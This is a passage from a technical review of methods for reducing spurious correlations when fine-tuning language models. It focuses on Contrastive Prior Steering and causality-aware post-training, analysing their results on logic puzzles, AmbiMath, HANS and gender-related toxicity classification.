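The evidence for models already in use is weaker. When prompts for classifying the sentiment of tweets were reworded with synonyms, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 85% in patterns that counted as familiar and 48% in the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, although it is unknown whether its training included these prompts. Shaib and colleagues counted a pattern as familiar for an example if the model had answered that example correctly in the original wording. A model that answers similar wordings consistently would therefore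 show a gap even if it had not linked grammar to subject. The researchers' controlled experiment avoids this problem, but the correlation it shows comes from fine-tuning. Neither test isolates the effect of the original pretraining on raw text.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) gives more direct evidence that models bring unhelpful associations to a new task. It uses PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles that state some rules and ask whether a conclusion follows. GPT-4o was right on 85% of puzzles whose rules agree with common sense, but on only 67% when swapped terms made the rules implausible. The logic was equally valid in both, so the model was probably drawing on what it already associated with the terms. Similarly, Matton and colleagues' models tended to follow a user's misleading opinion before any fine-tuning. In such cases,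 a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights would make the problem harder to correct.

### Replacing the familiar terms

Gui and Ji's method, causality-aware post-training (CAPT), tries to keep the model's ability to read a problem while removing the associations that mislead it. It has two steps:

1. **Event estimation:** GPT-4o-mini identifies the things and events in a question and replaces each with a placeholder. It works from two or three examples that people have checked.
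2. **Event intervention:** a program replaces the placeholders with random capital letters.

"Every tabby is a cat" might become "Every K is a D", with each letter standing for the same word throughout the puzzle. The trainer fine-tunes on the rewritten questions and rewrites the test questions the same way. The letters have to be random because a fixed order can become a new cue. When Gui and Ji assigned the letters alphabetically, the model learned faster at first but ended with clearly worse results.

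They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B with LoRA on PrOntoQA and on CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. The table shows accuracy after training on worked reasoning as well as answers. "Full" means 90% of the data.

| Training | PrOntoQA, plausible | PrOntoQA, implausible | CLadder, plausible | CLadder, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 100 examples | 99.5% | 70.8% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
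| CAPT, 100 examples | 87.5% | 82.5% | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| Ordinary, full | 100% | 74.0% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| CAPT, full | 99.5% | 93.0% | 93.1% | 94.6% |

On the implausible PrOntoQA puzzles, CAPT with 100 examples beat ordinary training on the full set by 8.5 points. More data of the same kind did little to reduce the model's reliance on familiar terms. On CLadder, where plausibility made almost no difference, CAPT with 100 examples did better than ordinary training with 100 but much worse than ordinary training on the full set. The main difficulty there was learning the task, and 100 examples were too few for that.

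Gui and Ji's claim that CAPT lowers accuracy on plausible questions by no more than 3% holds for the full training sets, but with 100 PrOntoQA examples accuracy fell by 12 points. Every test question must also go through GPT-4o-mini, which adds cost and a second source of errors.

They tested only reasoning tasks with two possible answers, in which the names of things are irrelevant by design. Toxicity and sentiment depend on what the words mean, so the same rewriting could remove the evidence along with the spurious cue. In Liu and Avci's experiment, replacing only the identity words with a placeholder sharply lowered F1.

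### When to stay close

A simplified model with one number shows why the same penalty can help or harm. Let $r$ be the model's reliance on a cue, from 0 to 1. The data pull it towards $r_D$ with strength $h$, and the penalty pulls it towards its pretrained value $r_0$ with strength $\lambda$. If both losses are quadratic, the total is lowest at

$$r = \frac{h\,r_D + \lambda\,r_0}{h+\lambda}.$$

Suppose the penalty and the data have equal strength. If the pretrained model's reliance on a spurious feature is 0.1 and biased data would raise it to 0.9, the penalty helps by limiting it to 0.5. But if the pretrained reliance is 0.9 and good data would lower it to 0.1, the penalty keeps it at 0.5, preserving much of the reliance that fine-tuning would have removed.

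The cues planted by Chew and colleagues clearly fit the first case, because the filter created the link between "movie" and bad reviews. The implausible logic puzzles resemble the second case. Real toxicity data probably involve both, since comments can strengthen an association the model already has.

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) found that a fine-tuned model's social bias usually depends more on the fine-tuning data than on the pretrained model. On two classification tasks, reducing bias in the pretrained model did little to reduce the classifier's bias after fine-tuning, and differences in the fine-tuning data explained that bias better. Pretraining still had some influence, because simple changes to how often words occurred together in the fine-tuning data did not remove the bias. The models in these experiments were free to move away from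 their starting weights. A strong penalty on doing so could make the starting biases matter more. Those biases also appear to matter more when users adapt a model by prompting alone, which *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* examines.

A trainer can check which case applies by prompting the pretrained model with a few dozen counterexamples before fine-tuning. If it does better on them than the fine-tuned model, a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights is worth trying. If it also fails on them, fine-tuning has to change that behavior, and a general distance penalty hinders the change. Gradient projection, as in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, is more selective than a distance penalty.

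## How Contrastive Prior Steering works, and tests with a planted cue

Contrastive Prior Steering (CPS), Gao and colleagues' method, uses two sentences about the task during training. The *positive prior* states the intended rule, and the *negative prior* states a plausible but misleading one. Such sentences can name the cue that should not decide the label, so they can be more selective than a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights, which limits good and bad changes alike.

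### Rules that depend on the prompt

The simplest way to use such a sentence is prompt fine-tuning, in which the trainer puts it in front of every training example. But the model may then follow the rule only when the sentence is present. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Conditional Language Learning with Context*, demonstrated this kind of dependence in a setting where it was useful. (All three later worked on CPS.) They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 on 18 medical textbooks. If every text $x$ has the same topic $c$, its probability splits into two factors:

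$$p(x) = p(x \mid c)\,p(c).$$

Ordinary fine-tuning raises both factors, so the model learns medical facts but also assigns more probability to medical topics everywhere. The researchers put the sentence "Following is an excerpt from a medical textbook" before each text and left its words out of the loss, so that training mainly raised the first factor. When they later tested the model without the sentence, it had learned the medical content as well as an ordinarily fine-tuned model, but the probability it assigned to medical topics had hardly changed. A random string of letters and digits worked about as well as the sentence, because the model learned to predict medical text after that string.

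In prompt fine-tuning the same effect is a drawback, since the trainer wants the model to follow the rule when the sentence is gone.

### One training step

CPS turns each training example into three versions, or views. One is the original, one has the positive prior in front, and one has the negative prior in front. The correct answer is the same in all three. For each batch of examples, the trainer takes these steps:

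1. Compute the ordinary loss, $\mathcal{L}_0$, on the original examples.
2. Compute the losses $\mathcal{L}_+$ and $\mathcal{L}_-$ on the versions with the positive and the negative prior. Only the words of the answer count towards a loss.
3. Combine the three:
$$\mathcal{L}_{CPS} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda(\mathcal{L}_+ - \gamma\mathcal{L}_-).$$
4. Compute the gradient $g$ of the total and multiply it by $\min(1, 1/\|g\|)$, so that its length is at most 1. This is called gradient clipping.
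5. Update the LoRA weights.

The model gets neither sentence at test time.

Suppose that $\mathcal{L}_0$ is 0.8, $\mathcal{L}_+$ is 0.5 and $\mathcal{L}_-$ is 1.2. For a one-word answer, these losses correspond to probabilities of 45%, 61% and 30% for the correct word. Gao and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.1 and try values of 0.3, 0.5 and 1 for $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the total is

$$0.8 + 0.5\,(0.5 - 0.1 \times 1.2) = 0.99,$$

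and its gradient is $\nabla\mathcal{L}_0 + 0.5\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_+ - 0.05\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_-$. If this gradient had a length of 4, clipping would divide every slope by 4. The step would be shorter but would point the same way.

Because of the minus sign, training makes the correct answer *less* likely after the negative prior. In a biased dataset, the misleading rule also gives the correct answer to most examples, so a model that applies the rule when the prompt states it will have a low $\mathcal{L}_-$. Raising $\mathcal{L}_-$ discourages whatever computation the model used. All three views use the same LoRA weights, so the change can carry over to examples with no prior.

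The formula does not guarantee this carry-over. The model could learn to answer badly only when the negative prior is present, much as LLaMA 2 learned to expect medical text only after a certain string. For the method to work, the model must also react differently to the two sentences. If it ignored both, all three losses would be equal and the total would be $1.45\,\mathcal{L}_0$, which is plain fine-tuning with a larger loss.

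### A small weight on an unbounded loss

The negative term's influence can grow during training, even with a weight of 0.05. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct answer. Minimizing cross-entropy raises the raw score from which the model computes $p$, with a gradient of size $1-p$ that shrinks as the answer becomes likely. The negative term subtracts this loss, so it lowers the score instead, and its gradient grows as the answer becomes unlikely. The table compares the example above with a possible later stage, in which the model has learned the training examples but gives a different answer after the negative prior.

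| View | Probability, early | Weighted pull, early | Probability, late | Weighted pull, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | +0.551 | 99% | +0.010 |
| Positive prior | 61% | +0.197 | 99% | +0.005 |
| Negative prior | 30% | −0.035 | 30% | −0.035 |

The negative pull is about 5% as strong as the other two combined in the early stage, and more than twice as strong in the late stage. The pulls act on answers to different prompts, so how much they conflict depends on how much the model's computations for those prompts overlap.

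The total loss also has no lower limit, because $\mathcal{L}_-$ is subtracted and grows without bound as the probability after the negative prior approaches zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Negative Preference Optimization*, a paper on unlearning, which means training a model to forget certain texts. Subtracting the loss on those texts, with no other term, soon made the model produce gibberish. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), a later work on unlearning, makes the same point and adds that an ordinary loss on other data can keep the process in balance.

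CPS has two ordinary losses, $\mathcal{L}_0$ and $\mathcal{L}_+$, and Gao and colleagues saw no numerical divergence in their runs. Clipping gives only partial protection, because it limits the size of each step but not how far the model can move over many steps in the same direction.

### AmbiMath: two rules that fit every example

Gao and colleagues built AmbiMath to separate what a model learns from the sentence and what it learns from the data. Each of the 200 training examples gives two numbers and an output, such as 13 and 17 with the output 15. Adding 2 to the first number gives 15, and so does subtracting 2 from the second. Both rules fit every example, so the training set doesn't favor either one. The test uses pairs for which the rules give different outputs. For 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3.

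The positive prior states which number determines the output, and the negative prior names the other number. Neither mentions adding or subtracting 2, which the model has to work out from the examples. The first number is in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, so a prior can identify a number by position or by language. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the exact answer under the intended rule, with no prior in the test prompt.

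| Number the rule uses | Plain fine-tuning | Prompt fine-tuning | Positive term only | Negative term only | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 65.3% | 54.2% | 64.7% | 65.1% | 96.3% |
| Second | 34.7% | 51.6% | 91.6% | 91.8% | 100.0% |
| Chinese | 65.3% | 56.3% | 69.5% | 26.7% | 96.8% |
| English | 34.7% | 36.8% | 73.2% | 92.1% | 97.4% |
| Average | 50.0% | 49.7% | 74.8% | 68.9% | 97.6% |

The two scores for plain fine-tuning add up to 100%, which suggests that the model had learned the arithmetic and always followed one of the two rules, using the first about two-thirds of the time. Its training didn't indicate which rule the trainer wanted.

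Reversing the sentence is a strong test of whether its meaning affects what the model learns. A method that ignores the sentence produces the same model whichever number the sentence names. Each test answer can fit only one of the rules, so such a method's average score over opposite sentences cannot exceed 50%, apart from variation between runs. Prompt fine-tuning does no better. CPS scores at least 96% in both directions with the same training examples, so here the content of the sentence determines which rule the model learns.

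Prompt fine-tuning taught the model something, but much of it depended on the prompt. Its average rose from 49.7% to 72.7% when the prior was restored to the test prompt. The average for plain fine-tuning stayed near 50%, so stating the rule at test time did not help a model trained without it. CPS averaged 95.0% with the prior and 97.6% without it.

CPS also worked when the roles were reversed, so that the prior gave the operation, such as adding 2, and the model had to infer from the examples which number to apply it to. Across four wordings, CPS scored 88% to 91% for adding 2 and 95% to 99% for subtracting 2. Prompt fine-tuning scored 26% for adding and 78% for subtracting.

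The wording of the priors makes some difference. Three rewritten pairs for the original task averaged 95.3%, 89.9% and 93.8%, and the lowest single score, 85.8%, was still far above the baselines. Gao and colleagues chose their training recipe without using any examples that separate the two rules, whereas many of the methods based on group labels needed counterexamples to choose their settings. But Gao and colleagues report only one score per setting and don't measure how much scores vary between training runs.

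### What the negative term adds

Adding the negative term to the positive one raised the average from 74.8% to 97.6%. There are two possible reasons for this. One is the subtraction, and the other is that the model trained on one more kind of prompt, which might make what it learns less dependent on any particular wording. The key control keeps all three views and changes a single sign:

$$\mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda(\mathcal{L}_+ + \gamma\mathcal{L}_-).$$

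This multi-view control uses the same sentences, weights and amount of computation as CPS. If it did as well as CPS, the benefit would come from training on several prompts. If it did much worse, the benefit would have to come from the minus sign that makes the method contrastive. Dropping the negative term is a less informative test because it removes the third prompt as well as the subtraction.

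The negative-only variant gives the subtraction some indirect support, because it averaged 68.9% even though its only added term makes correct answers less likely. But it was unreliable. When the prior named the Chinese number, the model followed the intended rule only 26.7% of the time, far less often than after plain fine-tuning. Both single-term variants also did much better when the right answer came from the second number, so they seem to have pushed the model towards that number partly regardless of the sentence's content.

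Gao and colleagues also tried to remove the risk of an unbounded loss by passing the combined prior term through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_b\,\sigma(\mathcal{L}_+ - \gamma_b\mathcal{L}_-).$$

The best run of this version averaged only 64.5%, with 95.3% for the second number but 20.0% for the Chinese one. They suggest that the sigmoid flattens out once the model starts to treat the two priors differently, which weakens the correction. Whether this explanation holds depends on $\gamma_b$. If $\gamma_b$ was also 0.1, the slope of the sigmoid would be about 0.06 when both losses are 3, as they might be early in training. The slope would rise to 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25, when $\mathcal{L}_+$ had fallen to zero and $\mathcal{L}_-$ was still 3. In that case, the correction would be weakest at the start, before the model had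 settled on a rule.

A bound could apply to the subtracted part alone. The loss in *Negative Preference Optimization* replaces the subtraction with

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{p_{ref}}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $p_{ref}$ is the answer's probability under the model before unlearning and $\beta$ sets how quickly the pull fades. This loss never falls below zero, and it stops pushing once $p$ is far below $p_{ref}$. Used in CPS, it would leave the positive term at full strength. Gao and colleagues leave better bounded versions to future work.

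### A harder rule

In a harder version of AmbiMath, the output equals both $2a+5$ and $3b-2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers. For example, 4 and 5 give 13 under either formula. The intended rule is $2a+5$. CPS reached 61.6% on pairs where the formulas disagree, compared with 10.5% for plain fine-tuning.

The same experiment tested another way to use a prior, by having a language model write out the reasoning for each training answer and then training on those explanations. The model that wrote them had access to the correct outputs, but the fine-tuned model scored 0%. Both formulas fit the training answers, so an explanation can reach the right output with the wrong formula. The score alone does not show that this is what happened.

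It is also unclear why CPS missed 38.4% of cases. The model may have failed to resolve the ambiguity and used $b$, or it may have resolved it correctly by choosing $a$ but got the formula wrong.

### The direction of early updates

To see whether CPS changes the course of training, Gao and colleagues compared gradients during the first epoch of the task with the first number as the intended input. At several points, they computed the average gradient $g$ of each method's loss over the 200 training examples. They then computed two reference gradients on examples that separate the rules. One, $g_{ref+}$, came from answers that follow the intended rule, and the other, $g_{ref-}$, from answers that follow the competing rule. Their alignment margin is

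$$M = \cos(g, g_{ref+}) - \cos(g, g_{ref-}).$$

The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. A positive margin therefore means the update is closer to the one that would teach the intended rule.

| Training | Margin after one epoch | Accuracy after one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −0.278 | 1.5% |
| Prompt fine-tuning | 0.192 | 2.5% |
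| CPS | 0.966 | 94.5% |

For CPS, the margin was still slightly negative (−0.094) after a fifth of an epoch, when accuracy was 0%. Both then rose, which fits the idea that the priors steer the model early, but Gao and colleagues do not claim that this proves the mechanism. The CPS model followed the intended rule by the end of the epoch, so the high margin could be a result of learning the rule as well as a cause.

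The margin is also a poor predictor for plain fine-tuning. After one epoch it pointed towards the second number, but the finished model used the first number about two-thirds of the time. The comparison covers only plain fine-tuning, prompt fine-tuning and the full method. Without the multi-view control or the single-term variants, it cannot show whether the subtraction changed the direction.

### Word overlap in HANS

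For natural language inference, Gao and colleagues used 1,000 MNLI pairs and merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment". The positive prior asks for the full meaning of both sentences and warns against answering "entailment" because of shared words. The negative prior recommends that shortcut. The table shows accuracy on both halves of HANS and on 1,200 ordinary MNLI pairs.

| Model | Training | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MNLI |
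|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain | 99.9% | 39.2% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt | 98.9% | 42.3% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CPS | 98.7% | 47.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Plain | 99.2% | 45.1% | 92.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Prompt | 99.5% | 43.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CPS | 99.0% | 50.3% | 92.9% |

CPS improved accuracy on the counterexamples by 8.3 points for Llama and 5.2 for Qwen. Accuracy on the entailment half fell by 1.2 points or less, so the models did not simply answer "non-entailment" more often on all examples. The differences on MNLI are too small to distinguish from noise with 1,200 pairs.

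Still, both models misclassified about half of the counterexamples. The gains are also less certain than the 30,000 test pairs might suggest, because the paper reports no measure of variation between runs. D'Amour and colleagues' experiments with random seeds showed that runs can vary in this way even when their scores on ordinary tests match. The experiment also lacks a multi-view control, so part of the improvement could come from training on more varied prompts.

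The positive prior also names all three shortcuts that HANS tests. Gao and colleagues did not use HANS to choose a model, but they knew which mistakes it tests for. A trainer who knows only that the model might be relying on something superficial could not write such a precise prior, and might see a smaller gain.

### Why the gains are smaller outside AmbiMath

The number of counterexamples probably isn't the main reason. AmbiMath has none, but a random thousand MNLI pairs would contain only about two by Tu and colleagues' count, so the MNLI data hardly favour the intended rule either.

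A more likely reason is that the rules in AmbiMath are about equally easy, so a small push can decide which one the model learns. In HANS, checking for shared words is much easier than working out whether one sentence implies another. The harder arithmetic task fits this explanation. Its two formulas are also similar in difficulty, and CPS still gained 51 points over plain fine-tuning, although its final accuracy was lower than on the easier task.

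The negative term may also target the shortcut less precisely on real data. In AmbiMath, the misleading rule gives the correct answer to every training example, but many MNLI pairs, such as entailments with few words in common, don't fit the shortcut. If the model follows the negative prior on such a pair, the correct answer might have a probability of 5%, and the subtracted loss pulls on it with a force of 0.95 before weighting. On a pair where the shortcut works and the probability is 90%, the force is only 0.10. The subtraction would then act more strongly on examples where the shortcut had already failed than on those where it needs to be discouraged. Applying the negative term only to examples that fit the misleading rule would test this.

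No other group appears to have published a replication or critique of CPS yet. There is some reason to expect its results to vary with the task. Shuieh and colleagues compared three established training methods on data with planted patterns. One was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the other two, DPO and KTO, learn from judgements about which answers are better or acceptable. None was best in every setting, and the ranking depended on both the task and the type of spurious pattern. CPS has been tested in far fewer settings, all chosen by its designers.

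## Matching full-data training on toxicity with a tenth of the examples

Gao and colleagues also tested CPS on real comments and report that it matched plain fine-tuning on the full training data with only a tenth of the examples. They took gender-related comments from the Jigsaw data and trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to output 1 for a toxic comment and 0 for a harmless one. The positive prior is an instruction to judge a comment by its context and actual meaning, with a note that mentioning a gender or another identity is not toxic in itself. The negative prior is an instruction to predict "toxic" whenever a comment mentions such an identity.

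### Results with all the training data

The table gives Macro F1 averaged over the four gender groups.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.761 | 0.707 |
| Prompt fine-tuning | 0.728 | 0.701 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.797 | 0.722 |
| Multi-view control | 0.833 | 0.770 |
| CPS | 0.864 | 0.817 |

CPS improved on plain fine-tuning by 0.103 with Llama and 0.110 with Qwen. The multi-view control, which adds the negative-prior loss instead of subtracting it, achieved 70% of that gain with Llama and 57% with Qwen, so most of the benefit did not depend on the contrast between the two priors. Subtracting the loss added a further 0.031 with Llama and 0.047 with Qwen.

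The second of these figures is uncertain. Gao and colleagues also published Qwen scores for each gender group, and the CPS scores among these average 0.794. Using that average, the subtraction added only 0.024.

With Llama, CPS also made the groups more equal:

| Gender group | Toxic F1, plain | Toxic F1, CPS | Macro F1, plain | Macro F1, CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.567 | 0.760 | 0.756 | 0.863 |
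| Male | 0.558 | 0.763 | 0.749 | 0.862 |
| Transgender | 0.523 | 0.767 | 0.718 | 0.859 |
| Other | 0.714 | 0.800 | 0.820 | 0.872 |

The gap in Macro F1 between the best and worst groups shrank from 0.102 to 0.013. For Qwen, it grew slightly, from 0.107 to 0.129, and comments about transgender people remained the hardest to classify.

### What "full" means

Gao and colleagues trained models on 1/30, 1/10, 1/3 and all of their training comments. With a tenth of the comments, CPS reached a Macro F1 of 0.767, compared with 0.761 for plain fine-tuning on all of them. With a thirtieth, CPS scored about 0.71 and plain fine-tuning scored below 0.50.

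The "full" data are the training set prepared for this experiment. A third of that set is 6,464 comments, so it has about 19,400 in total, and a tenth is about 1,940. The whole Jigsaw dataset has 1.8 million comments. Borkan and colleagues count 53,429 that mention women, 44,484 that mention men and 2,499 that mention transgender people, with some overlap. The "full" set is therefore about 1% of all the comments and at most 36% of those that mention a gender. Plain fine-tuning on all the available comments might score well above 0.767.

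CPS still benefited from more data. Its score rose from 0.767 with a tenth of the comments to 0.864 with all of them, so a trainer who already has 19,400 labels would get a much lower score by using only a tenth of them.

This comparison omits the stronger baselines. The multi-view control scored 0.833 on the full set, so it could lose 0.072 when trained on a tenth of the data and still match plain fine-tuning on the full set. CPS lost 0.097. If the control lost no more than about three-quarters as much, the headline result would hold without any subtraction. A word list would also be an easy benchmark for the smallest set, since a simple list beat both trained classifiers in Liu and Avci's test with scarce data.

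Plain fine-tuning on 1/30 of the data scores close to the 0.46 that a classifier would get by never flagging anything if 15% of the comments were toxic. The model had therefore barely learned to detect toxic comments, possibly because it had too few updates. The published training times imply one update for every four comments, which gives 162 updates on the smallest set and about 4,850 on the full one. Plain fine-tuning could go through the small set several more times without extra labels. In the time that CPS takes for its 162 updates, it could make more than 1,300. If the extra updates raised its score, some of the advantage of CPS on small datasets would come from the amount of training.

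### A margin of 0.006

A lead of 0.006 is too small to show that CPS on a tenth of the data is better, although it does suggest that the two are roughly equal. Gao and colleagues used three random seeds for each point in the data comparison. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $s$. The difference between two three-seed averages then has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 0.82\,s.$$

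For 0.006 to be twice the standard error, $s$ would have to be below 0.004.

Fine-tuning is often less stable than that. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 13 language tasks with five seeds each. The standard deviation across seeds was only 0.07 percentage points on a large set of question pairs, but 2.8 points on a test of word meanings and 18.2 on a small inference set. Larger training sets tended to give steadier scores, but the link was weak. Individual predictions can change even when the average score is steady. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy varied by about 0.24 points, yet two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. These results come from a much smaller model with all its weights trained, so we cannot infer the value of $s$ for Llama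 with LoRA from them.

The small test groups also add noise. If the plain model had caught one more toxic comment in the "other" group, which probably has only 34 comments, its average would have risen by 0.013, about twice the margin.

The comparison may also be between a three-seed average for CPS and a single run of plain fine-tuning on the full data. The full-data score equals the average of the group scores for plain fine-tuning in the main results. In those results and the tests of other negative priors, Gao and colleagues report ten accuracies for the transgender group. All ten match a whole number of correct answers out of 209, which would be unlikely if they were averages over three seeds.

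A test of the weight $\lambda$, which sets how strongly the priors influence training, gives another idea of the noise. Gao and colleagues trained Llama with eight values and kept the other settings fixed:

| $\lambda$ | Average Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.646 |
| 0.2 | 0.699 |
| 0.3 | 0.737 |
| 0.4 | 0.710 |
| 0.5 | 0.738 |
| 0.6 | 0.705 |
| 0.8 | 0.664 |
| 1.0 | 0.733 |

They conclude that CPS works over a range of weights, because 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 give similar scores. But the weights between these give lower scores, and raising the weight from 0.8 to 1.0 increases Macro F1 by 0.069, more than ten times the margin. Much of this variation is probably noise, since there is no obvious reason for the true effect of the weight to rise and fall like this. The three best weights are also the three that they tried in their main experiments. All eight scores are far below the 0.864 in the main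 results and mostly close to the CPS scores for small training sets, so this test may have used only part of the data.

### Training time

CPS takes 6.73 seconds per update, about eight times as long as plain fine-tuning, which takes 0.81. Processing three versions of each comment would account for a factor of about three, and two of those versions are also longer because they contain a prior. Peak memory use was the same for both, at 11.53 GiB.

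Gao and colleagues argue that the total time to reach a given score matters more than the time per update. They compare CPS on 1/30 of the data with plain fine-tuning on 1/3, and report that CPS was both faster and more accurate. This comparison does not match the full-data claim, which concerns CPS on a tenth and plain fine-tuning on everything. Using the same time per update and the same number of comments per update, we can estimate the other runs:

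| Run | Comments | Updates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS, 1/30 | 646 | 162 | 18 minutes (measured) |
| Plain, 1/3 | 6,464 | 1,616 | 22 minutes (measured) |
| CPS, 1/10 | about 1,940 | about 485 | 54 minutes (estimated) |
| Plain, all | about 19,400 | about 4,850 | 65 minutes (estimated) |
| CPS, all | about 19,400 | about 4,850 | 9 hours (estimated) |

CPS saves little computing time at equal scores. Its main saving is about 17,500 labels, which would probably cost far more than an hour on a graphics card. After training, a CPS model needs no more computation to run than a plain one, because users don't have to include the priors.

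### More toxic comments caught, or fewer false alarms

If CPS worked by removing a shortcut from gender words to toxicity, it should reduce false alarms on comments that mention a gender. Gao and colleagues do not report false alarms separately, but we can work out from their scores how the number changed.

Let $E$ be the share of comments that a model misclassifies. The definition of F1 then gives the share of all comments that are toxic and correctly flagged:

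$$TP = \frac{F1_{+}\,E}{2(1-F1_{+})}.$$

For comments about women, plain fine-tuning of Llama has $E = 0.096$ and a toxic F1 of 0.567, so $TP = 0.063$. With CPS, $E = 0.061$ and toxic F1 is 0.760, so $TP = 0.097$. Both models were tested on the same comments, so CPS caught 34 more toxic comments per 1,000. It classified 35 more comments per 1,000 correctly overall, so fewer false alarms can account for only about one of those corrections.

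The same calculation for the other large group and for Qwen gives:

| Model and group | Extra toxic comments caught, per 1,000 | False alarms avoided, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, female | 34 | 1 |
| Llama, male | 39 | 2 |
| Qwen, female | 23 | 12 |
| Qwen, male | 19 | 11 |

Rounding in the published scores could change each figure by two or three. The Qwen figures use the per-group scores, which average 0.794 for CPS. For comments about transgender people (counts out of 209), Llama catches 11 more toxic comments and raises three fewer false alarms, while Qwen catches four more and raises three fewer.

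With Llama, nearly all the improvement came from catching more toxic comments. If 13.7% of the test comments about women are toxic, as in the wider Jigsaw data, plain fine-tuning missed 54% of the toxic ones and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the harmless ones. CPS cut the share missed to about 30% and left the false positive rate almost unchanged at 2.4%. Qwen showed more of the intended drop in false positives, from about 3.0% to 1.7% on the same assumption, but it too gained more from catching toxic comments.

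A small number of false alarms is not surprising given the training data. If every training comment mentions a gender, the mention cannot help separate toxic comments from harmless ones. A model that followed the negative prior would flag every comment and, if 15% are toxic, be wrong about 85% of the time, so plain fine-tuning would not favor that rule. In AmbiMath, by contrast, the misleading rule gave the right answer to every training example. A model trained on these comments could still learn to associate some gender words with toxicity more than others, because comments about transgender people are toxic more often than comments about women.

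Gender is also a poor category for finding this shortcut. When Borkan and colleagues tested Perspective on real comments, they found the strongest bias towards toxicity for comments about Black, homosexual and Jewish people. Comments about men were among the least affected. On their template sentences, a later version of Perspective had a Negative AEG of −0.13 for "female", meaning that harmless sentences with the word usually scored lower than harmless sentences without it. The value for "transgender" was 0.32, a clear bias towards toxicity, but only a small share of Jigsaw's gender comments mention transgender people.

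### Preference training raises F1 in another way

The preference-training baseline shows why Macro F1 alone can mislead. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_w)}{p_{ref}(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{p_{ref}(y_l)}\right]\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $p_{ref}$ the probability under the model before fine-tuning, and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function. The loss falls as the model raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with where it started. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the pressure fades as that gap grows.

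Gao and colleagues made the correct label the preferred answer and the opposite label the rejected one. With only two labels, the rejected answer adds no information, so the method changes the loss but adds no data or prior knowledge. It still raised Llama's average Macro F1 from 0.761 to 0.797.

For comments about women, accuracy fell slightly, from 90.4% to 90.2%. DPO caught about 15 more toxic comments per 1,000 but raised about 17 more false alarms. Toxic F1 still rose because the model had been missing so many toxic comments that catching more of them raised the score more than the extra false alarms lowered it. Lowering the plain model's threshold might have a similar effect without new training.

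CPS caught more toxic comments than the plain model with no increase in false alarms, so its gain did not come only from a shifted threshold. Still, comparing the models at a single threshold exaggerates CPS's lead if that threshold is a poor choice for the plain model. It would be fairer to use the threshold that works best for each model on validation data.

### How the wording of the priors matters

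The reference prior that Gao and colleagues used to compare wordings contains a warning against judging by identity words and an instruction to catch all toxic content. The instruction fits Llama's improvement better than the warning does, because most of the plain model's mistakes were missed toxic comments.

They also tried a ten-word prior that never mentions gender, and two other negative priors. One recommends relying on a vague "subjective impression" based on whether the text feels connected to gender. The other encourages the opposite mistake from the original negative prior by telling the model to ignore possible toxicity unless the language is explicit.

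| Priors, Llama 3.1 8B | Average Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Main pair | 0.864 |
| Ten-word prior with no mention of gender | 0.852 |
| Negative prior based on a vague impression | 0.860 |
| Negative prior that under-detects toxicity | 0.857 |

The ten-word prior kept 88% of the gain over plain fine-tuning, so a trainer may not need a long or precise sentence to get most of the benefit. Training with a short sentence also takes less compute. But the result casts some doubt on the claim that CPS works by teaching the model to ignore gender, since a prior that doesn't mention gender can hardly teach the model to ignore it.

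Two negative priors that encourage opposite mistakes also led to similar classifiers. Steering a model away from under-detection should make it flag more comments than steering it away from over-flagging. But for comments about women, the model caught about four fewer toxic comments per 1,000 with the under-detection prior than with the original one.

The average slightly overstates how well the under-detection prior did relative to the original prior, because it got one more comment right in the tiny "other" group. Without that group, the original negative prior averages 0.861, the vague one 0.855 and the under-detection one 0.837. The difference is largest for comments about transgender people, where errors rose from 17 to 23 out of 209. The content of the negative prior may therefore matter somewhat, but six more errors in what appear to be single runs are weak evidence.

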